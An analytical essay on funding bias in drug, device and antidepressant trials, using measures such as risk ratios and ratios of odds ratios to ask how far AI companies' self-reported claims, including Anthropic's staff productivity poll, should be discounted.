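# Industry-sponsorship bias in drug, tobacco and energy research as a guide to how far AI developers' own results should be discounted

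## What a funding effect is and why it matters for claims about AI

A funding effect, also called sponsorship bias, is the tendency of research results or conclusions to favour whoever paid for the research. It has been measured most thoroughly in medicine, where drug companies pay for many trials of their own products and others run enough trials of the same products to allow a comparison. The evidence from tobacco and fossil-fuel companies is less tidy. The same problem arises in artificial intelligence (AI), because the companies that build the leading models also produce much of the evidence about what those models can do, and outsiders cannot check all of it. Anyone who relies on that evidence has to decide how far to discount it, and it is unclear whether the record from older industries can supply a number.

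In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a poll that nobody outside the company could repeat. It asked 130 employees from its research teams about Mythos Preview, a Claude model that the public could not use. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with it as without any AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports the poll, adds that the true gain was probably somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the biases in such an estimate.

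Accepting the fourfold figure can change a reader's forecast of AI progress by years. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, responds to an earlier appearance of the figure in Anthropic's own documents. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that AI help was worth about as much as having every employee work 1.55 times as fast. On that view, the median forecast put an "Automated Coder", roughly an AI able to take over an AI company's programming, four years away. Believing in a true fourfold speed-up would have cut that to about 1.3 years.

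Some of the gap between 4 and 1.55 may have nothing to do with trust, because producing four times the output on one's own projects is a weaker claim than the whole company working four times as fast at everything. Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey's questions. But part of the gap does depend on how much a reader trusts a company reporting on itself. A discount is the amount by which a reader lowers a reported figure, or the weight given to it, because of who reported it.

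The same thing happened with real readers in November 2026, when those who had discounted AI companies' claims more heavily had more room to be surprised. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up research and development (R&D) at the company. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the assessment at face value and moved strongly towards shorter timelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor changes, having already believed what the AI companies were saying about themselves.

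### Fraud, error and the tilt in between

A funding effect is a pattern across many studies in which results vary with who paid for the research. It can exist even if every study is truthful, so it differs from fraud, which means inventing or falsifying data. It also differs from honest error, which has causes unrelated to who paid.

Staff surveys show why ordinary error should be separated from the funding effect. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February and thought that a survey in it gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size, the framing, and METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Most of those faults would weaken a university's survey just as much, and people who overrate how much AI helps them will presumably do so whoever is asking. The funding effect is the extra tilt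 in results that appears when the sponsor gains from the answer, and detecting it requires comparing sponsored work with other work on the same question. Even then, a difference does not prove distortion, since a company that funds only the trials it expects to succeed will get more favourable results even if every trial is run honestly.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe how companies shape research on their own products, mostly without fraud. Their paper argues a case from chosen examples and does not count how often each method occurs, but it is a good guide to where to look. Adding the wording of conclusions to their methods, a sponsor can act at any of these stages:

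- Choice of question: pick a comparison the product should win, or study some other cause of the harm.
- Design: choose the subjects, the outcome and the length of study that suit the product.
- Analysis: apply a lenient statistical test to benefits and a strict one to harms.
- Publication: release the favourable results and withhold or recast the rest.
- Wording: write a conclusion warmer than the numbers beneath it.
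- Choice of researchers: fund scientists who already lean the right way, then leave them alone.

Analysis is the least visible of these to a lay reader. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare studies of Meta's platforms. Internal research on benefits to well-being counted a result as significant at p < 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than one time in ten. Collaborations that looked for harm around the 2020 US election used a stricter method that corrects for the number of outcomes tested. One of them found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after, so the study reported no significant effect. By the looser standard, the result would have been significant even after correction. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, and the contrast does not show that anyone meant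 to mislead, but it does show that the choice of test can determine whether a result is reported as significant.

Study design can matter even more, as one of Anthropic's own tests shows. The company collected 129 moments from real working sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and had a separate Claude model judge whether the AI's proposed next step was better than the human's. Mythos Preview's proposal was judged better 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move had already been strong, the models' proposals were judged better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic published both numbers and warned that the main test was not a like-for-like comparison. Publishing only the 64% would have been accurate, but readers would not have seen how much the result depended on which moments were chosen.

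Selective publication means publishing favourable results and withholding or recasting the others. The usual remedy is pre-registration, in which researchers publicly record a study's plan and main outcome before they run it, so that others can tell if the study goes unpublished or the outcome is switched. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a technology company that can continually run tests on its own platform can try several designs in private and then register the one that worked.

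### Which past cases to compare with

A reader needs past cases to estimate how much to discount a new claim. A reference class is the group of past cases with which a new case is compared. The base rate is how often, or by how much, something happened in that group. For example, if outsiders had re-tested fifty products and found that the makers' figures were a tenth too high on average, that tenth would be the base rate for the next product of the same sort.

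It is hard to say what counts as "the same sort". We could group Anthropic's poll with company-funded drug trials, because a company with a stake in the answer ran it. We could equally group it with people's estimates of their own productivity, which need not involve a sponsor, or with what firms tell the public before a share sale. Each class would give a different base rate, and no fact about the poll determines which class is right. Drug trials are very practical to use because people have counted them, but that has no bearing on how closely they resemble a staff poll.

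Researchers measuring a funding effect also have to decide which results count as favourable to the sponsor. For a drug this is fairly clear, since a favourable result shows that the drug works and does little harm. A high estimate of how much Claude speeds up Anthropic's research might please investors, but it also brings the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Readers could take this statement as salesmanship or as an unwelcome admission, and if they can't tell which, they don't know in which direction to discount it.

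### Three ways to measure it

Studies of the funding effect report their results in measures that are easy to confuse. The table below gives invented figures for 200 trials of one drug meant to prevent relapse. The drug's maker paid for half of the trials, and each trial had 100 patients on the drug and 100 on placebo.

| | Sponsored trials | Other trials |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trials favourable to the drug | 80 | 50 |
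| Trials not favourable | 20 | 50 |
| Relapses among 10,000 patients on the drug | 3,750 | 4,000 |
| Relapses among 10,000 patients on placebo | 5,000 | 5,000 |

A risk ratio is the share of one group with an outcome divided by the share of another group with the same outcome. Here, 80% of sponsored trials and 50% of other trials are favourable, which gives a ratio of 1.6, so sponsored trials are favourable 1.6 times as often as the others.

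The odds ratio compares odds instead of shares. The odds of a favourable result are 80 to 20, or 4, among sponsored trials and 50 to 50, or 1, among the others, so the odds ratio is 4. Reading this as "four times as likely" would be badly wrong, because sponsored trials are only 1.6 times as likely to be favourable. The two measures differ more when the outcome is common. If only 8 of the 100 sponsored trials and 5 of the 100 others had been favourable, the risk ratio would still be 1.6, but the odds ratio would be about 1.65.

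The ratio of odds ratios is calculated from patients' outcomes rather than the trials' conclusions. In the sponsored trials, the odds of relapse are 3,750 to 6,250, or 0.6, on the drug and even on placebo, so the odds ratio is 0.6. In the other trials, it is 4,000 to 6,000, or about 0.67. Dividing the sponsored odds ratio by the other gives 0.9. Because relapse is a bad outcome, a smaller odds ratio means a better drug, so a ratio of odds ratios below 1 means that the sponsored trials make the drug look better.

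Sponsored trials show the drug cutting relapses by 12.5 percentage points, and the other trials show 10. That gap is modest compared with the gap in favourable verdicts, 80 against 50. The two gaps can differ because a trial usually counts as favourable if its result reaches statistical significance or if its authors recommend the drug. A small increase in the measured effect makes many nearly significant results significant, and a generous conclusion changes the verdict without changing patients' outcomes.

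More frequent favourable results and larger reported effects are separate findings, and only the second shows how far to lower a figure. Dividing the sponsored benefit of 12.5 points by the 1.6 in the table would give about 7.8, well below the 10 that the independent trials found. The correct adjustment uses the ratio of odds ratios. Dividing the sponsored odds ratio of 0.6 by 0.9 gives 0.67, the odds ratio in the independent trials. Much of the best-known evidence, including the Cochrane review of drug and device trials, consists of frequencies. This evidence gives readers reason to expect flattering comparisons and to ask which ones are missing, but it doesn't show how far to reduce a claimed fourfold speed-up.

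### What AI developers publish, and who else can test

A self-reported result is one that a company publishes about its own product. When an AI company launches a model, it normally publishes a release post with a table of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI models. In SWE-bench, for example, a model receives real software with a real bug report and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's tests. A longer document, the system card, describes how the company tested the model's abilities and dangers. Some companies also write risk reports, in which they argue for a conclusion about how much danger their models pose. These can exist in a public version and a fuller private one, as METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes.

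Statements about a company's internal use of AI are newer and harder to classify. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, took the headline from that release, and its meaning depends heavily on how "leads" is defined. Figures from training are rarer still. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model captures the patterns in text before later training turns it into an assistant. Kaplan was responding to a similar release by OpenAI and remarked that AI companies seldom share such data.

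One document can mix self-reported results with other people's. *When AI builds itself* cites METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. A few paragraphs later, the document gives Anthropic's own count of code, in which the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A discount for self-reporting should apply only to the eightfold figure, because the 12-hour figure comes from METR.

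Once a model is on public sale, anyone with the money and the tasks can attempt an independent re-run. This is the same test carried out by someone who neither makes nor sells the product. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models this way for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so one flattering score counts for less. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also test models.

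Outside evaluators can be only partly independent, however. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and these companies have also given it free access to models. Outsiders also need a company's permission to examine what happens inside it. In 2026, Anthropic let METR examine internal data on terms that allowed Anthropic to redact anything not already public and METR to disclose that redactions had been made. Anthropic has also announced plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams.

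## Drug and device trials: how often and by how much sponsors' results look better

The most quoted figures on funding effects come from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four co-authors for Cochrane, an international organisation that gathers and appraises medical evidence. They looked for papers that had already compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors, rather than assessing trials one by one. They found 75 such papers and pooled the results where they could. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

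Sponsored studies reported favourable results on efficacy (whether the product works) 1.27 times as often as other studies. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, was 1.17 to 1.37. Sponsored studies also reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). Both figures are risk ratios, so if 60% of independent studies favoured the product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76% of sponsored ones did. The two ratios are close, which suggests that most of the gap is already in the results and that generous wording adds only a little. Wording does have some effect, since the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results only 0.83 times as often as those of other studies.

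The review is inconclusive on harms. Sponsored studies had favourable safety results 1.37 times as often, but only four papers supplied data and the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93. Cochrane describes the harms results as "similar", which is too reassuring, because the true rate of favourable results could be about a third lower in sponsored studies or nearly three times as high. Another 19 papers compared the size of the reported benefits, but their findings conflicted and their data were presented too differently to pool.

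Results from individual studies vary widely around these averages, partly because the studies use different standards of comparison. *Randomised trials in context* describes a count by Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl of 546 registered trials of five classes of drug. The outcome was favourable in 85% of trials with an industry sponsor, 72% with a non-profit sponsor and 50% with a government sponsor. The risk ratio is therefore 1.7 when industry trials are compared with government trials, but only about 1.2 when they are compared with non-profit ones.

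Some studies find no significant difference. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Guimarães, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 178 hand-surgery trials, of which only 32 had industry funding. The main outcome was favourable in 46.9% of the industry-funded trials, 37.3% of trials with no funding and 34.1% of trials with other funding (p = 0.503). Comparing the industry-funded trials with all the others gives a risk ratio of 1.29 for favourable outcomes, with an interval of roughly 0.8 to 2, and 1.35 for favourable conclusions. These ratios are almost exactly the same as Cochrane's. The review is too small to confirm Cochrane's figures, but it shouldn't count as evidence against them.

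### Quality checks did not explain the gap

Cochrane's review found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of the standard criteria for risk of bias: whether patients were assigned to treatments truly at random, whether the staff enrolling them could foresee the next assignment, whether too many patients dropped out, and whether the researchers reported all the outcomes they had measured. Sponsored studies were satisfactory 1.25 times as often on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment.

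The evidence does not quite support Cochrane's inference of an industry bias that the standard tools cannot explain. The tools grade how well researchers carried out the comparison they chose, and a company can carry out an easy comparison flawlessly. Guimarães and colleagues make this point about their own field, where industry-funded trials scored much like the rest on Cochrane's checklist. But a flawless trial of a good drug would also pass every check and favour the sponsor. The checks therefore rule out only careless conduct, of the kinds they cover, as the main explanation for sponsors' better results.

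### Better drugs or easier comparisons

*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* likens research on industry sponsorship to a medical study in which industry funding is the treatment and the body of medical research is the patient. The comparison fails in one important way, because companies choose which trials to fund instead of assigning funding at random. Whatever guides their choice may also produce the favourable results, a problem statisticians call confounding.

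Even without bias, sponsors' results could look better because companies back better drugs. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, cites a median cost of $21.4 million for a large, late-stage (phase 3) trial funded by industry. A company has good reason to spend that only on a drug that did well in earlier tests. A public funder may test a drug that is less likely to work, or an old one that nobody profits from.

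Companies may also test their drugs against weaker alternatives. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* covers 157 trials from three leading medical journals between 2018 and 2020. The industry-funded trials more often had statistically significant positive findings and were significantly more likely to compare the drug with a placebo or with nothing. Beating a placebo is usually easier than beating the best existing treatment, and even an accurate trial against a placebo can leave a doctor not knowing which of two drugs to prescribe.

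*The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) collected 509 trials from *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and compared the odds of a good outcome on the new treatment with the odds in the control group. A higher odds ratio here means the new treatment did better. The ratio was 1.92 in trials with only for-profit funding and 1.32 in trials with only non-profit funding.

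In drug trials, the gap was widest for surrogate endpoints, which are indirect measures such as a laboratory test or a scan. The odds ratios on these were 4.10 and 1.66, although only 11 non-profit drug trials used them. On clinical endpoints, such as survival or relief of symptoms, the odds ratios were 1.55 and 1.29. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado report no difference between these last two, which is hard to reconcile with confidence intervals that barely touch, but the gap is certainly much smaller than for surrogates.

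Better drugs probably don't fully explain the pattern, because it also appears when companies test their drugs against each other's. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* reports on trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. Among the industry-sponsored trials, the odds of a significant result in favour of the test drug were about 20 times as high when its own maker paid. The confidence interval is very wide, from 4 to 93, and the difference in odds is larger than the difference in percentages. If 30% of the other industry-sponsored trials had favoured the test drug, about 90% of those funded by its maker would have done so, which is three times the share. The result could also reflect confounding, since the maker of the strongest statin has the most to gain from a head-to-head trial. Antidepressants allow a cleaner test, because researchers can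 compare trials of the same drug under different sponsors.

### Comparing trials within one meta-analysis

A meta-analysis pools trials of a single question, such as whether a certain drug prevents relapse better than a placebo. Researchers calculate the ratio of odds ratios between its commercially funded trials and the others, then average these ratios across many meta-analyses. This removes much of the confounding, including from any tendency of companies to back better drugs, because each ratio compares fairly similar trials of the same treatment.

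*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies of this type, covering 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials. The overall ratio was 0.95 (interval 0.85 to 1.06), which slightly favours the funders. The data are therefore consistent with moderate exaggeration, no exaggeration, or results slightly less favourable to the funders.

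The team had planned in advance to split the eight studies by what each set out to measure. The ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17) in studies of commercial funding as such, and 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97) in studies of the risk that a commercial funder had influenced the trial. If the two kinds of study did not differ, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in fifty.

A larger project, Commercial Funding in Trials (COMFIT), pools the underlying data of 17 such studies instead of relying on published averages. Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues explain in *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical trials* that seven of the 17 had funding data but had never published an analysis of its effect. Including these seven helps because researchers who look for a funding effect and find none may be less inclined to publish.

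*Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, presented by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues at a 2022 congress on peer review, described the cleaned database of 554 meta-analyses and 4,936 trials. Its preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) came from only the largest of the 17 studies, about a fifth of the data, and was not the main analysis. Cochrane Denmark and CEBMO's *Annual Report 2025*, from the Danish research centre that leads COMFIT, gave 2026 as the expected date of the main publication. It had apparently not appeared by early December 2026, so the 2023 figures remain the best matched estimate.

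The table applies these ratios to two hypothetical drugs, one that actually cuts the relapse rate from 50% to 40% and one that has no effect. It assumes that trials without commercial bias measure both effects correctly.

| Ratio of odds ratios | Where it comes from | Apparent benefit when the true benefit is 10 points | Apparent benefit of a useless drug |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1.06 | 2023 review, studies of funding as such | 8.6 points | −1.5 points |
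| 0.95 | 2023 review, all eight studies | 11.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 0.90 | COMFIT, preliminary | 12.5 points | 2.6 points |
| 0.88 | 2023 review, studies of funder influence | 13.0 points | 3.2 points |

Nejstgaard and colleagues describe the 0.88 as an exaggeration of 12%, but that percentage applies to the odds ratio. In the table, the same exaggeration raises a benefit of 10 points to 13, a 30% increase, and makes the useless drug appear to work. So even if the ratio is well measured, reported benefits can't all be reduced by the same percentage, because the right correction depends on how well the product really works.

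### Why 1.27 and 0.95 can both be right

Cochrane counted how often results were favourable, while the matched studies measured the size of the benefit. As in the invented relapse trials, a small difference in the size of the benefit can go with a large difference in how often results are favourable.

Matching also leaves out some of the effect of a company's choice of comparison treatment, which a sceptic would want to measure. If a company tests its drug against a placebo and a university tests the same drug against its best rival, the trials answer different questions and will usually end up in different meta-analyses, so the ratio doesn't reflect the company's choice. An unmatched comparison can show a much larger difference. In the 509 trials from the three journals, the odds ratios of 1.92 and 1.32 give a ratio of 0.69 when bad outcomes are counted instead of good ones, compared with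 0.95 for matched trials. Better drugs and easier tests may both contribute to that gap, but these data can't separate their effects.

Whether the choice of comparator should count as bias depends on the reader's question. The matched figure is the relevant one for judging the accuracy of a single reported number. Judging whether the whole published record on a drug favours its maker requires a wider comparison, because a record made up of accurate results against weak comparators still favours the maker.

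COMFIT dropped every meta-analysis in which all the trials had the same type of funding, since it offered nothing to compare. Products that only their makers had tested therefore contribute nothing to the matched estimate. Companies may well be more careful when they know that others are testing the same product. If so, the matched ratio understates the tilt in sponsors' favor where nobody else can check the results, as with many claims from inside AI companies. COMFIT also lacked funding information for 35% of its trials. Both matched and unmatched figures omit trials that companies never published.

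### Money and control over the study

The difference between 1.06 and 0.88 suggests that a company's money does little by itself and that the bias comes from what the company does inside the trial. This is plausible, because a company that only donates pills to a university's trial cannot choose the statistical test, withhold the paper or soften the conclusion. Yet *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* treats free drugs as a form of funding, so the label "industry-funded" can cover both this donor and a company that runs the whole trial.

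The evidence for the distinction is still thin. It comes from comparing two groups of studies, only eight in total, and the groups could easily differ in other ways, such as the treatments they covered. Nejstgaard and colleagues ask for confirmation because their results differ from earlier findings.

Companies that fund trials usually control them too. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined the randomised trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. They found 69 industry-sponsored trials and only 12 more that had industry funding but seemed independent in their conduct. Academic authors entered the data without involvement from the sponsor or a contract research firm in only one of the 69. Most of the sponsored studies in Cochrane's comparison were therefore probably company-controlled.

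An AI developer that publishes benchmark scores for its own model pays for the test, runs it and writes it up, so the figure for funder influence fits its results better than the figure for funding alone. METR's outside assessments look more like company-supported trials with independent investigators, although Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public material.

Trial reports have not always made the funder's role clear. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to reporting finished trials, asks researchers to state exactly what the funder did in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. One of its model statements comes from a trial in which Merck, the funder, took part in every stage from study design to writing the report.

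Two recent studies compare company-funded trials by how involved the company was. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* (Ornelas, Pazini and colleagues, 2024) examined 82 trials of monoclonal antibodies, a class of drugs used against cancer and many other diseases. Conclusions were favourable in 47 of 58 trials (81%) where the sponsor held the data and the right to publish, and in 14 of 22 (63.6%, though the abstract has 63.3%) where it did not. The risk ratio is 1.27, coincidentally the same as Cochrane's, but the confidence interval of 0.91 to 1.79 includes 1, so the result is compatible with no difference.

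The same trials differed more clearly in whether they acknowledged a need for further studies. Only 26% of those with sponsor-held rights did, compared with 68% of the others (p = 0.0005). The team ran ten comparisons, but this difference would still be significant after correcting for that.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 highly cited trials. Of the 409 with any industry funding, 89% reached conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product. The share was 92.1% where companies were the only funders and 80.2% where they shared the cost with others, a risk ratio of 1.15 and an odds ratio of 2.9. The sample probably overstates how often industry-funded trials favour the sponsor's product, because trials that establish a new treatment tend to attract more citations than those that fail.

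Conclusions favoured the sponsor in 92.7% of trials analysed only by industry statisticians and 87.4% of other industry-funded trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This gives little support to the idea that control over the analysis is the main reason sponsors' trials look favourable, although with nearly nine in ten of the other trials already favourable, there was little room for a larger difference. Siena and colleagues point instead to trial design and favourable interpretation of results, and they caution that their findings do not necessarily prove bias.

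*Randomised trials in context* describes a count of 546 drug trials by Bourgeois and colleagues that is harder to reconcile with the idea that money alone has little effect. Among trials with a non-profit sponsor, 85% of those with a company contribution had favourable outcomes, compared with 62% of those without one. The rate for trials sponsored by industry was also 85%. Contributing may have given the companies influence over the trials, or they may have contributed to the trials most likely to succeed.

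Outsiders could test some of these explanations by reanalysing the patients' data, but companies rarely make that possible. Siena and colleagues found that others could already obtain the data for one of the 303 trials funded by industry alone, compared with 15 of the remaining 297. Full protocols were available much more often, for 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 72% of the rest.

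## Antidepressant trials: the same drugs tested by different sponsors

A company's trials may favor its drug because of bias, because the drug is better, or because the test was easier. Psychiatric drug trials make it possible to separate these explanations, because rival companies, and sometimes universities or governments, have tested the same pairs of drugs against each other.

Wyeth launched the antidepressant Effexor in 1993, when Eli Lilly's Prozac was already a blockbuster. Over the next decade and a half, it funded trials comparing the two. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, counted fourteen trials that Wyeth alone had funded and three with other funding. Effexor did better than Prozac in twelve of the fourteen, but in only one of the other three. All seventeen trials were double-blind and measured the same standard outcomes. Three trials are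 too few to support a conclusion, and chance alone would produce a split this lopsided about one time in eight. Oostrom therefore made the same comparison for every pair of drugs that allowed it.

### One pair of drugs at a time

The main sample has 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, with 1,215 arms (groups of patients who all get the same treatment). Oostrom took the trials from two earlier meta-analyses, which left her little room to pick convenient ones. An arm counts as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer paid for the trial, employed an author, hosted the data on its website, or appeared in the authors' declared conflicts of interest. In a Wyeth trial of Effexor against Prozac, only the Effexor arm counts as sponsored.

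Paroxetine, sold as Paxil, shows how the calculation works. In placebo trials with its maker's involvement, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded, meaning that their depression score fell by at least half, compared with 31% on placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In trials without the maker's involvement, 25% responded on paroxetine and 23% on placebo, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for this pair is the difference between these advantages, 14 points. Subtracting the placebo response accounts for some groups of patients improving more readily than others, whatever they take.

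Across all the pairs, a drug did 0.17 standard deviations better against the same comparison treatment when its maker was involved in the trial, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.27. The standard deviation here measures how widely results vary between trial arms. Sponsored drugs were also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage (the average was 24%) and 28 points more likely to have the best result in their trial (the average was 39%).

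The estimated effect falls from 0.17 to 0.14 after adjusting for the time since a drug's approval, and to 0.10 if larger trials get more weight or if trials from before 1991 are excluded. For antipsychotics alone, it is 0.09 and not statistically significant. The effect is probably real, but 0.17 is towards the high end of these estimates.

Oostrom's data also partly support the two innocent explanations. Companies did test more effective drugs than other funders did. For a given drug, they also chose comparison treatments that were 0.13 standard deviations less effective on average. Without matching, sponsored arms outperformed the rest by 0.38 standard deviations, more than twice the matched figure, although some of that gap arises only because placebo arms count as unsponsored.

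### Whether to take off a third or a half

Oostrom describes the sponsorship effect as 49%, because 0.17 is about half of 0.35, the average advantage of an arm over its comparison. She concludes that removing the effect would cut a sponsored drug's advantage by about half. That would be right if 0.35 were the average for sponsored drugs. If 0.35 were the average for unsponsored drugs, a sponsored drug's advantage would be 0.52, and removing 0.17 would cut it by a third.

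The 0.35 is an average over all 1,215 arms, sponsored or not. It includes the placebo and weakest arms, which score zero because the other arms are measured against them. Those zeros lower the average, so the advantage of a typical sponsored drug must be well above 0.35.

Oostrom's *Online Appendix* has enough detail for a rough estimate of the sponsored arms' average. One version of the analysis scores each arm against the placebo or weakest arm in its whole trial. In that version, the average across all arms is 0.45, about 48% of arms are sponsored, and sponsored arms score 0.38 higher than the others, so the sponsored average is about 0.65. The sponsorship effect is 0.18, so removing it would cut the sponsored average by about 28%.

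A discount of a little under a third has better support than a discount of a half, although the raw results from placebo trials seem to support the larger one. In those trials, antidepressants beat placebo by 17.2 percentage points when their makers were involved and by 7.7 when they were not, a fall of 55%. But the 7.7 figure comes from only eight unsponsored drug arms, and the single unsponsored trial of paroxetine carries about half the weight. Without paroxetine, the two figures are 18.4 and 13.2, and the fall is again 28%.

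### Trial design and missing trials

Oostrom uses two studies of St John's wort, a herbal remedy, to show how study design can favour a sponsor. In 1996 a review with no sponsor concluded that the herb beat placebo in mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later ran a trial and concluded that the herb didn't work for major depression. Critics replied that Pfizer's patients were so ill that even the herb's keenest supporters wouldn't have expected it to help them.

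Oostrom found little sign of this in her own sample. Among trials of the same pair of drugs, sponsored trials came about four years earlier and had slightly older patients, but they were otherwise similar in size, length, dose, severity of illness and dropout rate. Adjusting for these differences only lowered the effect from 0.17 to 0.16. She also predicted how well each drug should have done given the kind of trial and patients. By that estimate, the sponsors' choices explained 4% of the effect, but the confidence interval runs from −38% to 45%, so design could still account for nearly half. She also could not test choices that the trial reports left out, such as how closely staff monitored patients.

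Unpublished trials seem to explain more. Oostrom had data on 77 of them. Each extra standard deviation of efficacy was associated with a 15-percentage-point higher chance of publication for sponsored arms, and a 3-point higher chance, indistinguishable from zero, for unsponsored arms. These estimates come from comparisons within drug pairs. In the raw data the difference is much smaller, with 9 points for sponsored arms and 6 for unsponsored arms.

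Adding the 77 trials to the sample reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. Oostrom thought many more were missing, because her data had results for only 23% of the 163 comparable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. That suggests researchers ran about four trials for every one in her data. If each unpublished trial in her data represents four like it, the effect falls by about 50%. If the whole sample is only a quarter of the trials researchers ran, and all the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones she had, the effect falls by about 90%.

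Oostrom's conclusion that publication explains most of the effect depends on these larger figures, which have wide margins of error and rely heavily on assumptions about trials whose results are unavailable. Some of the registered trials may never have finished. Only the 20% figure comes from results she had.

### What the regulator received and what journals printed

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it plans to use in its application, state in advance how it will analyse the data, and report the results by that method. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, covering 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for each trial.

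The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in print. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 appeared in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and 3 appeared as not positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive.

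The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. Correcting the journal figure means cutting it by 24%. In the FDA's data, the trials that were published had an average effect of 0.37, so leaving trials out accounts for the rise from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way papers reported the remaining trials accounts for the rest. These effect sizes are measured against the spread between patients, so they aren't on the same scale as Oostrom's 0.17.

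Leaving trials out of the record can make a drug look more effective than it is, even if every trial is run honestly. Suppose a drug has a true effect size of 0.31 and its maker runs 100 sound trials, each with 75 patients on the drug and 75 on placebo, about the typical size of those 74 trials.

1. Chance scatters the results. About two-thirds of the trials measure an effect between 0.15 and 0.47.
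2. A trial of this size needs a measured effect of at least 0.32 to reach statistical significance, and about 48 of the 100 get there.
3. Those 48 have an average effect of 0.45, and the other 52 average about 0.19.
4. The company publishes the 48. Anyone who pools them correctly gets 0.45 for a drug whose true effect is 0.31.

An AI company that privately tests several versions of a model and publishes the best score is filtering its results in the same way. When two rival companies each filter their results, they bias the published evidence in opposite directions. If Wyeth shelved the trials that Effexor lost and Eli Lilly shelved those that Prozac lost, each drug would win in its own maker's published trials even if the two were equally good.

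Selective reporting continues after the decision to publish. De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, added 31 trials of newer antidepressants to the original 74 and followed all 105 through each stage of reporting and citation.

| Stage | Trials that look positive | Trials that look negative |
|---|---:|---:|
| As the FDA judged them | 53 | 52 |
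| Published trials only | 52 | 25 |
| After ten papers omitted or switched unfavourable outcomes | 62 | 15 |
| Counting papers with any favourable spin as positive | 73 | 4 |

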